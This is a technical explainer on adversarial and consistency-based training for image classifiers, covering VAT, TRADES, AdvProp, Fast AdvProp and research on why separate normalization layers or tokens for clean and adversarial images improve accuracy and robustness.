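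When all the labels were available, random noise gave 57% of VAT's improvement on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. VAT also did slightly better on MNIST than adversarial training with labels, which had an error of 0.71% under an L2 budget. On CIFAR-10, VAT improved accuracy even with dropout and random shifts and flips already in use. That gain was smaller than the one from a better architecture, a 190-layer network that had already reached an error of 3.46% without VAT.

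The choice of direction mattered more when labels were scarce. On MNIST with 100 labels, random noise led to five times as many errors as VAT. On CIFAR-10, VAT's advantage was 3.7 points with 4,000 labels and 0.5 points with all labels. The exception is MNIST with 1,000 labels, where results with random noise varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much.

Random perturbations also make training noisier, because each step smooths the model in a different direction. On MNIST, the relative variation in the penalty's gradient was up to three times as large as with VAT. To check whether this explained the results, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each step, which reduced the variation to about VAT's level early in training. They also tuned the weight α for the random version only. VAT still did better, which is good evidence that the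 worst-case direction itself helps, at least on MNIST.

The budget that gave the best accuracy was sometimes large. On CIFAR-10, the perturbed images at the best ε were "on the verge of total corruption". Even larger budgets reduced accuracy, apparently because the model had to keep its predictions constant across images that looked nothing like real ones.

### Entropy minimization

A model could reduce VAT's penalty to zero by giving every input the same prediction. The labelled loss prevents this near the labelled examples, but it says little about the rest. For the harder image datasets, Miyato and colleagues therefore added an older technique, *entropy minimization*, which penalizes uncertain predictions:

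$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

For two classes, the entropy is 0.693 for an even split and 0.056 for a prediction of 99%. In a larger network, adding this entropy term to VAT cut the error from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN with 1,000 labels. With image shifts and, on CIFAR-10, horizontal flips, the combined method's error fell to 10.55% on CIFAR-10 and 3.86% on SVHN, the best published results at the time.

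The two penalties work well together because each blocks an easy way of satisfying the other. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained a small network with entropy minimization alone on two crescent-shaped clusters. The network became extremely confident everywhere, with a decision boundary that curved around individual points and cut through both clusters. VAT penalizes such a boundary because small steps across it change the prediction.

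### Re-evaluation and replacement

Oliver and colleagues also tested how much of the reported progress in semi-supervised learning was real. They gave every method the same network and 1,000 tuning trials, because earlier papers had used different networks and often poorly tuned baselines. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, training on the labelled images alone gave an error of 20.26%. VAT reduced this to 13.86%, or 13.13% with entropy minimization added. The best competing method was Mean Teacher, which trains the model to match the predictions of a running average of its own past parameters. Its error was 15.87%.

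VAT did well, but semi-supervised learning as a whole looked less impressive. Pretraining the same network on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then fine-tuning it on the 4,000 labelled images gave an error of 12.09% without any unlabelled data. Removing the ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's raised the error to 12.91%. Unlabelled images from classes outside the labelled set could also make a model worse than one trained without them.

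*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) replaced VAT's adversarial perturbation with strong *data augmentation*, which applies random combinations of rotations, colour changes and similar edits to each image. Like VAT, the method, UDA, trains the model to give matching predictions on clean and altered inputs, with the clean prediction as a fixed target. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, UDA reached an error of 4.32%. With only crops and flips, the error was 10.94%, about the same as VAT's best result, so most of UDA's advantage came from the stronger edits.

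Xie and colleagues argued that VAT's perturbations often contain fine-grained patterns that don't occur in real images, while augmentation produces varied, realistic ones. They also offered a simple model of why variety matters. Suppose two images are connected whenever augmentation can turn one into the other. A single label is then enough for a whole connected group. If all images fall into ten equally common groups, 40 randomly chosen labels leave a 1.5% chance that a new image's group contains no labelled example. With 100 groups, the chance is 67%. Large edits connect more images than small perturbations do, so they leave fewer groups. (The model assumes that augmentation never changes the correct label.)

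Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison in *FixMatch*. Their method labels a lightly edited image with the model's own prediction, if the model is confident enough, and then trains the model to give the same answer for a heavily edited version. On CIFAR-10 with only 250 labels, its error was 5.07%. Replacing the heavy edits with VAT's perturbations raised the error to 32.26%, not much better than the 36.03% for VAT itself. They used a lower confidence threshold with VAT's perturbations, but that is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap.

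VAT trains the model to keep its predictions stable under tiny input changes in the direction where it is most sensitive. Augmentation adds people's knowledge that a rotated or recoloured dog is still a dog, which the model can't derive from its own sensitivity. For photographs, that knowledge was far more useful. *DoubleMatch* (2022) describes semi-supervised research over the previous couple of years as dominated by methods like UDA and FixMatch.

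VAT is still useful as a component of other methods, especially for data where it is less obvious which edits preserve the label. *CPDA* (2026) uses it when adapting a time-series classifier from labelled data in one setting to unlabelled data in another. The smoothness penalty limits the damage from wrong labels the model assigned itself. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses VAT's perturbation to augment radio signals, which helps a model learn from only a few labelled examples to identify how a signal encodes its data. SMART applies a similar penalty to the embeddings of language models during fine-tuning.

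### TRADES: nearly the same penalty as a defence

TRADES, the defence that Yang and colleagues tested on MNIST, uses almost the same penalty to make models robust. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting a model's errors under attack into two kinds. Some inputs are wrong before any attack, and others are right but lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their objective has a term for each:

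$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x+\delta))\right]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's vector of class probabilities and *L* is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The second term uses the clean prediction in place of the label, as VAT does. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which the perturbation doesn't affect. The worst-case perturbation is therefore the same for TRADES and VAT, given the same budget and norm. Zhang and colleagues noted that their penalty needs no labels either, and Raghunathan and colleagues applied it to unlabelled images in a version of their robust self-training.

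TRADES has the same problem with the zero gradient at the clean input, and avoids it by adding a little random noise before the attack begins. It then takes many PGD steps under an L∞ budget (ten on CIFAR-10), whereas VAT takes one step under an L2 budget. Unlike VAT, TRADES lets the update change the clean prediction as well as the perturbed one.

TRADES seems to have used a larger budget than VAT on MNIST. VAT worked best with an L2 budget of 2.0. The main TRADES experiment allowed each pixel to change by 0.3, which permits an L2 length of up to 8.4, about four times as much if both used pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 budgets can't be converted as simply, because VAT's experiments first transformed the images in a way that changed the units.

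On CIFAR-10, the two methods had opposite effects on clean accuracy. VAT raised it from 93.3% to 94.2% with full labels. TRADES, with a penalty weight (1/λ) of 6, lowered it from 95.3% to 84.9% in Zhang and colleagues' network, which then had a robust accuracy of 56.6% against a 20-step PGD attack. The experiments used different networks and different attacks, so it isn't clear which difference turned the gain into a loss. The penalty weight clearly matters, though, because raising it from 0.1 to 5 in a smaller network with a fixed budget lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%.

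Robustness researchers still use the penalty. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked it in *SORA* as one possible warning sign that a model trained on one-step attacks was about to lose its resistance to stronger ones, although their own measure gave an earlier warning.

VAT also made models more robust. Miyato and colleagues found that a network trained with it made far fewer mistakes on virtual adversarial examples than one trained without it, though they didn't test it against PGD. They chose ε for accuracy on clean validation images, so they had no reason to keep a value that lowered it. Zhang and colleagues instead set ε to the size of the attack they wanted to resist, and accepted lower clean accuracy.

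## AdvProp: separate batch norms for clean and adversarial images

AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains an image classifier on clean and adversarial images together, with a separate set of normalization layers for each. Unlike VAT, it needs a correct label for every image.

### Batch normalization

As training changes a network's early layers, the values that reach its later layers shift too, and the later layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, set out to reduce this by fixing the average and spread of those values. Training handles images in batches. For each channel (the output of one filter in a convolutional layer), a batch norm layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² over all the images in the batch and all positions in them. It then transforms each value *x* in two steps:

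$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

The first step gives the channel a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The tiny constant *c* prevents division by zero. The second step applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns along with its other parameters, so the channel can take on whatever range works best, including its original one.

For example, if a channel has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

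During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. This would be undesirable at test time, so the layer then uses a fixed mean and variance, usually running averages from training. With batch norm, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading ImageNet network in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Batch norm became a standard part of image classifiers, though researchers still debate why it works so well.

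### Why a mixed batch may get the wrong statistics

Ioffe and Szegedy noted that normalized values have an expected mean of 0 and variance of 1 only if the whole batch comes from the same distribution. When half the images in a batch are clean and half are adversarial, they may come from different distributions.

As a simplified example, suppose the clean images give the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in some channel, and their adversarial versions give 4, 8, 12 and 16. The mean of all eight is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so the clean values become −1.27, −0.81, −0.35 and 0.12. The next layer in many networks replaces negative numbers with zero. With a scale γ of 1 and a shift β of 0, only one of the four clean values would remain above zero, whereas two would if the clean images were normalized separately. The problem continues at test time because the running averages describe the mixture,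 even if every test image is clean. A different scale and shift could correct the clean values, but the same correction would apply to the adversarial ones.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, compared batch norm statistics for clean and adversarial images in a 152-layer ResNet, a widely used type of convolutional network. They trained it on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16 and separate batch norms for the two kinds of image. In the 20 channels they sampled, the running means and variances differed substantially and tended to be larger for adversarial images.

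The trained network's accuracy also depended heavily on which norms it used. With the clean norms, its accuracy on clean images was 79.3%, compared with 78.9% for a network trained only on clean images. With the adversarial norms, its accuracy on clean images fell to 64.4%, but its accuracy against a 2,000-step PGD attack was 38.3%, compared with 20.9% for mixed training with one shared set of norms.

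In another test, Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch norm layers on clean images for a few epochs (passes through the training set). Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73.0%, so the filters learned from adversarial images were much more useful for clean images than the original accuracy suggested. These results show that the normalization layers matter a great deal, though later work disputes whether the wrong statistics are the reason.

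### One training step

Xie and colleagues first tried separating the two kinds of image into consecutive training phases, with 175 epochs on adversarial images and the rest on clean ones. They used the EfficientNet family of networks, which runs from the small B0 to the large B7. Compared with ordinary training, this raised B7's ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 84.8% but lowered that of the mid-sized B3 from 81.7% to 81.5%. They suspected that the clean phase partly overwrote what the network had learned from adversarial images.

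AdvProp trains on both kinds throughout. It minimizes the mixed loss, with one change:

$$\min_{\theta,\, \phi_{\text{main}},\, \phi_{\text{aux}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, \phi_{\text{main}}, x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, \phi_{\text{aux}}, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the shared parameters, which include all the convolutional filters. The main batch norm layers, φ_main, handle only clean images, and the *auxiliary batch norm* layers, φ_aux, handle only adversarial ones. Each training step works as follows:

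1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the network with PGD, running it with the auxiliary norms, to make an adversarial copy of each image.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main norms and compute their loss.
3. Run the adversarial images through the network with the auxiliary norms and compute their loss against the same labels.
4. Add the two losses and update the parameters. Both losses change the shared parameters, but each set of norms learns only from its own images.

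After training, the auxiliary norms are no longer needed, and the final network has the same size and speed as an ordinary one. During training, they increase B7's parameter count by only 0.5%.

Xie and colleagues used much weaker attacks than those that had produced robust ImageNet models. They tried budgets from 1 to 4, with one step at a budget of 1 and up to five steps at a budget of 4. The earlier attacks had used 30 steps and a budget of 16.

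"Clean" here means only that an image has no adversarial perturbation. By default, all EfficientNet training images, including the clean ones, went through AutoAugment, a data augmentation method that applies edits chosen by an automated search.

### Results on ImageNet and harder test sets

Xie and colleagues also tested their networks on three harder versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Performance on it is measured by mean corruption error, which is the network's error rate on each kind of corruption divided by that of an older network, AlexNet, then averaged across all 15 kinds. Lower is better. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen because classifiers find them difficult. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in each image but keeps the overall shapes.

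The results for B7 were as follows. "Mixed training" means the same clean and adversarial images with one shared set of norms.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Mixed training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |

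AdvProp raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points, which is about 350 more of the 50,000 validation images classified correctly. Its gains on the harder sets were several times larger, even though none of those sets contains the kind of adversarial perturbations used in training.

Xie and colleagues then built a larger network, B8, and AdvProp raised its accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best ImageNet result at the time without extra training data. With AdvProp, B8 also beat a network with 9.4 times as many parameters that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. But by February 2020, a version of B7 trained with the help of 300 million extra unlabelled images had reached 86.9%, according to *EfficientNets*, the documentation for the released models.

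The table also shows that separate norms added only 0.1 points to B7's clean accuracy, on top of the 0.6 points gained from mixed training. They accounted for a larger share of the improvement on the harder sets, almost half on ImageNet-C and more than half on ImageNet-A.

### Network size and attack strength

Smaller networks needed the separate norms more. These are clean accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

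| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed training, ε = 4 | AdvProp, ε = 1 | AdvProp, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| B3 | 81.7 | about 81.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| B5 | 83.7 | about 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

At a budget of 4, separate norms recovered most of the accuracy B0 had lost in mixed training, but B0 was still slightly less accurate than with ordinary training. It improved on ordinary training only with weaker attacks. B7 did best with the strongest attack in the table, which had a budget of 6 and seven steps and raised its accuracy to 85.3%. In mixed training, the same attack lowered B7's accuracy to 85.0%. Xie and colleagues suggested that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples, even with separate norms.

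For the small networks, a gain as small as 0.2 or 0.3 points may come partly from how the results were selected. Xie and colleagues reported the best of four attack strengths for each network, and measured all four on the same validation images they used for the final comparison, so AdvProp had four chances to beat one ordinary result. This matters less for the larger networks, because B5, B6 and B7 gained at least 0.4 points at every attack strength.

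The details of the attack made little difference. Removing PGD's random starting point left B7 at 85.2%, and removing the projection that keeps the perturbation within the budget gave 85.3%.

To find out why shared norms worked better in large networks, Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp networks on clean images using the auxiliary norms instead of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points in B0 but only 1.9 in B7. They inferred that larger networks represent clean and adversarial images more similarly, so a single set of statistics works better for both.

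Size can't be the whole explanation, because mixed training lowered accuracy in even the largest ResNets they tried. With a budget of 4, the changes from ordinary training, in percentage points, were:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Mixed training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | −1.4 | +0.8 |

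Here adversarial training lowered accuracy without the separate norms and raised it with them. Xie and colleagues thought the architecture might explain the contrast with EfficientNet, but the two families also had different training recipes. Xie and colleagues attributed the consistent accuracy losses in earlier ImageNet studies to weaker networks and much larger perturbation budgets, typically 16.

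Adversarial training with a well-chosen budget can also help with data other than photographs. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), it improved two bird-sound classifiers on unaltered recordings.

### Comparison with ordinary data augmentation

AdvProp is a form of data augmentation, since it trains on altered copies of the images, so it matters whether alterations that take less compute work as well. Xie and colleagues compared it with AutoAugment, starting from networks trained with only basic preprocessing. On B7, accuracy was 84.0% with basic preprocessing alone, 84.5% with AutoAugment, 84.9% with AdvProp, and 85.2% with both. The gains therefore overlapped somewhat, but adding either method to the other still raised accuracy.

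On B0, AutoAugment raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while AdvProp and the combination of the two each raised it by 0.3. These comparisons used an attack budget of 4, which was too strong for B0, and Xie and colleagues argued that AdvProp would match AutoAugment with a weaker attack.

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) came close to AdvProp even on B7 with a simpler method. It picked edits at random from a list of 14, with a single setting for their strength, and needed neither an attack nor an automated search. B7 reached 85.0% with this method, compared with 85.2% for AdvProp combined with AutoAugment.

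Even that 0.2-point difference is uncertain. *EfficientNets* lists a RandAugment version of B7 at 84.7%, but its developers held out about 25,000 training images to decide when to stop training. The AdvProp figures on the same page come from baselines without a held-out set, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Cubuk and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks of different widths and found that the best distortion strength rose steadily with width. The reason large EfficientNets do better with stronger attacks may therefore have little to do with adversarial examples in particular. Larger networks can overfit more easily, so they may benefit from stronger regularization of many kinds.

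Separate norms can help with ordinary edits too. Xie and colleagues tried AdvProp with three sets of norms: one for images without AutoAugment, one for images with it, and one for adversarial images. This raised B0 from 77.6% to 77.9% but left B7 at 85.2%. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) replaced the adversarial images with heavily edited ones, which went through the auxiliary norms while lightly edited images went through the main norms. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 77.9% on ImageNet, compared with 77.6% for heavy edits alone.

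### The cost of AdvProp

One *forward-backward pass* runs an image through the network to compute the loss, then works backwards to compute the gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass for each image. AdvProp needs one for each of its *K* attack steps, one to train on the clean image and one to train on the adversarial image. The total is *K* + 2, the same as for VAT with *K* power iterations. Training therefore takes about seven times as much computation with the five-step attack, and three times as much with the one-step attack that suited B0. These figures are slightly too high, because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not the parameters.

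The comparisons so far gave AdvProp and ordinary training the same number of epochs, but not the same amount of computation. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) compared them at equal computation. They first cut AdvProp's training on a ResNet-50 from 105 epochs to 15, so that it used no more computation than ordinary training. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.0% to 66.8%, nearly ten points below ordinary training. Since 15 epochs is a very short training run, this mostly shows that AdvProp can't make up for seeing each image far fewer times.

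### Fast AdvProp

Mei and colleagues then redesigned the method to bring its cost down to that of ordinary training:

- **One attack step.** This cuts the cost from seven times ordinary training to three. Clean accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, although the network became less accurate on corrupted images.
- **Fewer adversarial images.** AdvProp makes an adversarial copy of every clean image. Fast AdvProp attacks 20% of the images and uses the other 80% only as clean examples. An attacked image costs two passes and a clean one costs one, so the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Accuracy was still 76.6%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training.
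- **Fewer epochs.** Dividing 105 epochs by 1.2 leaves about 87, which makes the total cost equal to that of ordinary training.
- **Reused gradients.** The attack starts by adding random noise to the image. The backward pass that finds the attack direction can also compute gradients for the parameters, so the network trains on the noisy image at almost no extra cost.

PGD usually attacks a network in test mode, where batch norm uses fixed running averages. When the gradients were reused, training became unstable unless the attack used batch statistics instead. With that change, training accuracy reached 88.0% on adversarial images but only 73.3% on clean ones, although adversarial images should be harder. Mei and colleagues traced this "cheating" to batch norm, which lets information pass between images in the same batch. Shuffling the adversarial images between GPUs before the training pass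 broke up these batches and solved the problem.

Two further corrections produced the gain in clean accuracy. An attacked image enters training twice, once with noise and once with the adversarial perturbation, so Mei and colleagues halved the weight of each version. They also rescaled the gradients, because each set of norms receives gradients from only some of the images and would otherwise learn more slowly than the shared layers. With neither correction, accuracy was 76.20%, the same as for ordinary training. Halving the weights alone raised it to 76.27%, rescaling the gradients alone to 76.35%, and both together to 76.53%.

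The full comparison for ResNet-50 was:

| Method | Cost | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 76.2 | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7× | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, one step | 3× | 77.5 | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, five steps, 15 epochs | 1× | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one step, 35 epochs | 1× | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5 | 56.4 |

With equal training compute, clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.3 points for one-step AdvProp, which used three times the compute. The table doesn't include an ordinary network trained for three or seven times as long, so it doesn't show how much of full AdvProp's advantage could have come from extra computation alone. More epochs might not have helped much if the network was already overfitting.

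The small gain was also inconsistent. Fast AdvProp raised a ResNet-152's accuracy from 78.3% to 78.6% but left a ResNet-101's at 77.8%. When Mei and colleagues added Mixup or CutMix, two popular augmentation methods that blend pairs of images, clean accuracy was about the same with and without Fast AdvProp.

Performance on altered images improved more reliably. Fast AdvProp lowered the ImageNet-C error in all three ResNets, by 2.1 to 3.0 points, and also lowered it when combined with Mixup or CutMix. The pattern was similar in object detection, where a network has to both locate and name objects. On the COCO dataset, the standard detection score stayed at 35.8 while the score on corrupted images rose from 17.6 to 19.0.

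## Why separate normalization helps, and when it is unnecessary

AdvProp gives adversarial images their own batch norm layers, and in ResNets this turned a loss of clean accuracy into a gain. Researchers disagree about why. AdvProp duplicates each layer's mean and variance, along with its learned scale and shift. The original explanation was that the separate means and variances helped, but later experiments suggest the gain comes mostly from the separate scales and shifts.

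### The two-domain hypothesis

The original explanation came from a puzzling finding: training on clean images alongside adversarial ones made a network less robust when both shared normalization layers. When Xie and Yuille removed the clean images, their ResNet-152's accuracy under attack rose from 20.9% to 39.2%.

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, or distributions, so that a mixed batch gives the wrong mean and variance for both. This *two-domain hypothesis* suggests either normalizing clean and adversarial images separately or using a normalization layer that never pools statistics across images. They tried the second option with *group normalization*, which computes its statistics within each image. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 39.0%, almost as high as when training without clean images.

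AdvProp's results on network size also seemed to fit. Xie and colleagues treated the drop in clean accuracy from switching to the auxiliary norms as a measure of the distance between the clean and adversarial domains. Both this drop and the advantage of separate norms were smaller in larger EfficientNets. But switching norms changes the statistics and the scale and shift together, so we can't tell from the drop which of them matters.

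Results at small perturbation budgets are harder to explain with the hypothesis. Xie and Yuille found that networks with shared normalization stayed robust at a budget of 8, and they suggested that weaker attacks leave the clean and adversarial domains closer together. The domains should be even closer at a budget of 4, yet ResNets with shared normalization lost clean accuracy at that budget in the AdvProp experiments.

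### Separating the statistics from the scale and shift

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training when both kinds of image shared the same normalization statistics, scales and shifts. When each kind had its own scales and shifts but the statistics were still shared, robust accuracy was over 34%, matching AdvProp's setup, which separates the statistics too.

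Rebuffi and colleagues then tried group normalization and *layer normalization*, which both work on one image at a time, so a clean image can't distort an adversarial image's statistics. Robust accuracy still collapsed until clean and adversarial images each had their own scale and shift. This conflicts with Xie and Yuille's result for group normalization. They attributed the difference to Xie and Yuille's attack, which aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class and is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any wrong class.

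Those comparisons mainly concern robust accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, measured clean accuracy as well, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained it on the mixed loss with every combination of shared and separate parts. The clean accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Mean and variance | Scale and shift | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
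|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06 | 93.70 |
| Separate | Shared | 89.22 | 86.35 |
| Shared | Separate | 94.74 | 94.30 |
| Separate | Separate | 94.91 | 94.18 |

(Where a network had two versions of a part, these figures use the clean version.)

At the smaller budget, separate statistics alone raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points, while a separate scale and shift alone raised it by 6.7. At the larger budget, separate statistics alone greatly reduced clean accuracy. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 in the same paper reached 94.0%, so most of these gains only recover accuracy that mixed training had lost.

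The fully shared network's clean accuracy of 93.70% at the larger budget looks odd, because training against a stronger attack should lower it more. But this network had not become robust. It was 29.9% accurate against a ten-step PGD attack like the one used in training, and only 0.5% against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. It may have kept its clean accuracy by learning to handle the training attack specifically.

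### Are the statistics really so different?

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the statistics during training, so that adversarial images used the mean and variance of clean images and vice versa. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 31.3%, compared with 31.7% for the usual arrangement. Swapping incompatible statistics should have reduced accuracy far more, so it is hard to attribute the failure of shared normalization to mixing the two sets.

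Xie and Yuille observed that the running means and variances differed substantially between the two sets of norms, but Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison. The values that reach a norm layer depend on the scales and shifts in earlier norm layers, which also differ between the two sets. Suppose that in a simple network the first norm layer has a scale of 1 for clean images and 2 for adversarial ones, with no shift. Even if the two kinds of image were identical, the values reaching the next norm layer would be twice as large for the adversarial ones, so the running mean would be twice as large and the running variance four times as large.

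When Zhang and colleagues passed clean and adversarial images through the same scales and shifts, the difference in statistics almost disappeared in every layer. A network with the adversarial scales and shifts had a robust accuracy of 51.8% under PGD at 8/255 when its statistics were recomputed on clean images, and 51.3% when they came from adversarial images. With the clean scales and shifts, robust accuracy was zero for either set of statistics.

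In an ordinarily trained network, random noise and adversarial perturbations of size 16/255 shifted the statistics by similar amounts, but accuracy fell to 86.6% under noise and to zero under attack. The size of the shift is therefore a poor indicator of how hard the images are for the network.

### The two-task hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues proposed that mixed training gives a network two conflicting tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack. Under this *two-task hypothesis*, separate normalization helps because it gives each task some parameters of its own.

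Those parameters should then also work elsewhere in the network. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one shared set of normalization layers and two final layers, one for each kind of image. At a budget of 16/255, the adversarial final layer gave 28.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.7% for separate normalization layers. Under AutoAttack, the gap was wider, at 16.5% compared with about 23%.

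This supports the hypothesis as an explanation of robustness, but not of AdvProp's gain. With the clean final layer, clean accuracy was 91.4%, below both 94.2% for separate norms and 94.0% for ordinary training. A final layer may come too late in the network to resolve the conflict, or the budget may have been too large, since it was far above those that worked well for AdvProp.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the conflict directly, by keeping one set of normalization layers and penalizing differences between the clean and adversarial predictions, much as TRADES does. Accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%. Reducing the conflict can therefore make a network robust without improving its accuracy on ordinary images.

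### A separate token in a vision transformer

Rebuffi and colleagues had already tested separate parameters in a network without batch norm, a *vision transformer*. This kind of network cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and lets the vectors exchange information over many layers. It also has a *classification token*, an extra learned vector that doesn't come from the image. They used ViT-B16, which has patches 16 pixels wide and makes its final prediction from the patch vectors alone, so the token can affect the prediction only by influencing those vectors.

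They gave the network one token for clean images and another for adversarial ones, and shared everything else. They called the separate part an *adapter*, the usual name for a small set of parameters that adjusts a shared network to one task or kind of data. The second token added 768 numbers to a network of 86 million parameters. They also tried larger adapters, including separate position vectors, which tell the network where each patch belongs. With a budget of 4/255 and a two-step attack, the results on ImageNet were:

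| Training | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 82.64 |
| Mixed, everything shared | 0 | 82.37 |
| Mixed, separate tokens | 768 | 83.56 |
| Mixed, separate layer norm scales and shifts | 38,000 | 83.63 |
| Mixed, separate position vectors | 151,000 | 83.65 |
| Mixed, separate patch-to-vector layers | 591,000 | 83.51 |

This is the best evidence that separate parameters, even without separate batch statistics, can turn a loss of clean accuracy into a gain. The number and location of these parameters made little difference. Switching to the adversarial token gave a robust accuracy of 49.9%, so changing 768 numbers was enough to change the behaviour of the whole network.

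Rebuffi and colleagues then varied the weight on the clean loss in steps of 0.1. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised clean accuracy to 83.76%, 1.12 points above ordinary training. The last 0.2 points may come partly from picking the best of several settings.

The attack still had to be strong enough to fool the network. With two one-step attacks, clean accuracy fell to 81.3% and 81.0%, and the adversarial token gave no robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to defeat these attacks, so the attacks no longer regularized it. A five-step attack gave 83.60% clean accuracy, hardly better than a two-step attack.

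Adversarial training with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 also improved clean accuracy on all seven smaller datasets tested, including a rise from 94.63% to 97.07% on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy was lower than with ordinary training on two of the seven. These gains may be unusually large, because vision transformers without pretraining tend to do poorly on small datasets.

### Mixing the two tokens

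With two tokens, somebody has to choose which one to use at test time. Rebuffi and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging them:

$$\phi = \beta\, \phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\, \phi_{\text{adv}}$$

Here φ is the token the network uses, which is the clean token when β is 1 and the adversarial token when β is 0. Intermediate values of β traded clean accuracy smoothly for robust accuracy. The two tokens can be averaged because they were trained with the same shared network. Averaging all the parameters of two independently trained networks, one ordinary and one robust, failed immediately.

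A mixture of the two tokens was often best on images unlike those in the training set. With β = 0.9, accuracy on ImageNet was 83.69%. The average over ImageNet and seven variants, including sketches and corrupted photographs, was 61.23%, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training. Running the network once with each token and averaging the predictions raised the average to 62.18% but doubled the computation at test time.

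### Transformers that share everything

Other experiments found gains in transformers without any separate parameters. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of how architecture and training affect robustness on ImageNet, tested half-adversarial training, in which each batch contained equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, this raised clean accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0% for a ViT-B/16 and from 62.6% to 68.3% for an MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but combines them more simply. Convolutional networks lost clean accuracy.

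This appears to support the two-domain hypothesis, because transformers and MLP-Mixers have no batch statistics to distort, but the low starting accuracies suggest that adversarial images may instead have supplied regularization that the training recipe lacked. Tang and colleagues trained every architecture for 100 epochs with basic data augmentation, and transformers depend heavily on strong augmentation and regularization. When they used a recipe designed for transformers, the ViT started at 75.1% accuracy, and half-adversarial training lowered that to 74.7%, even with a budget of only 0.5/255.

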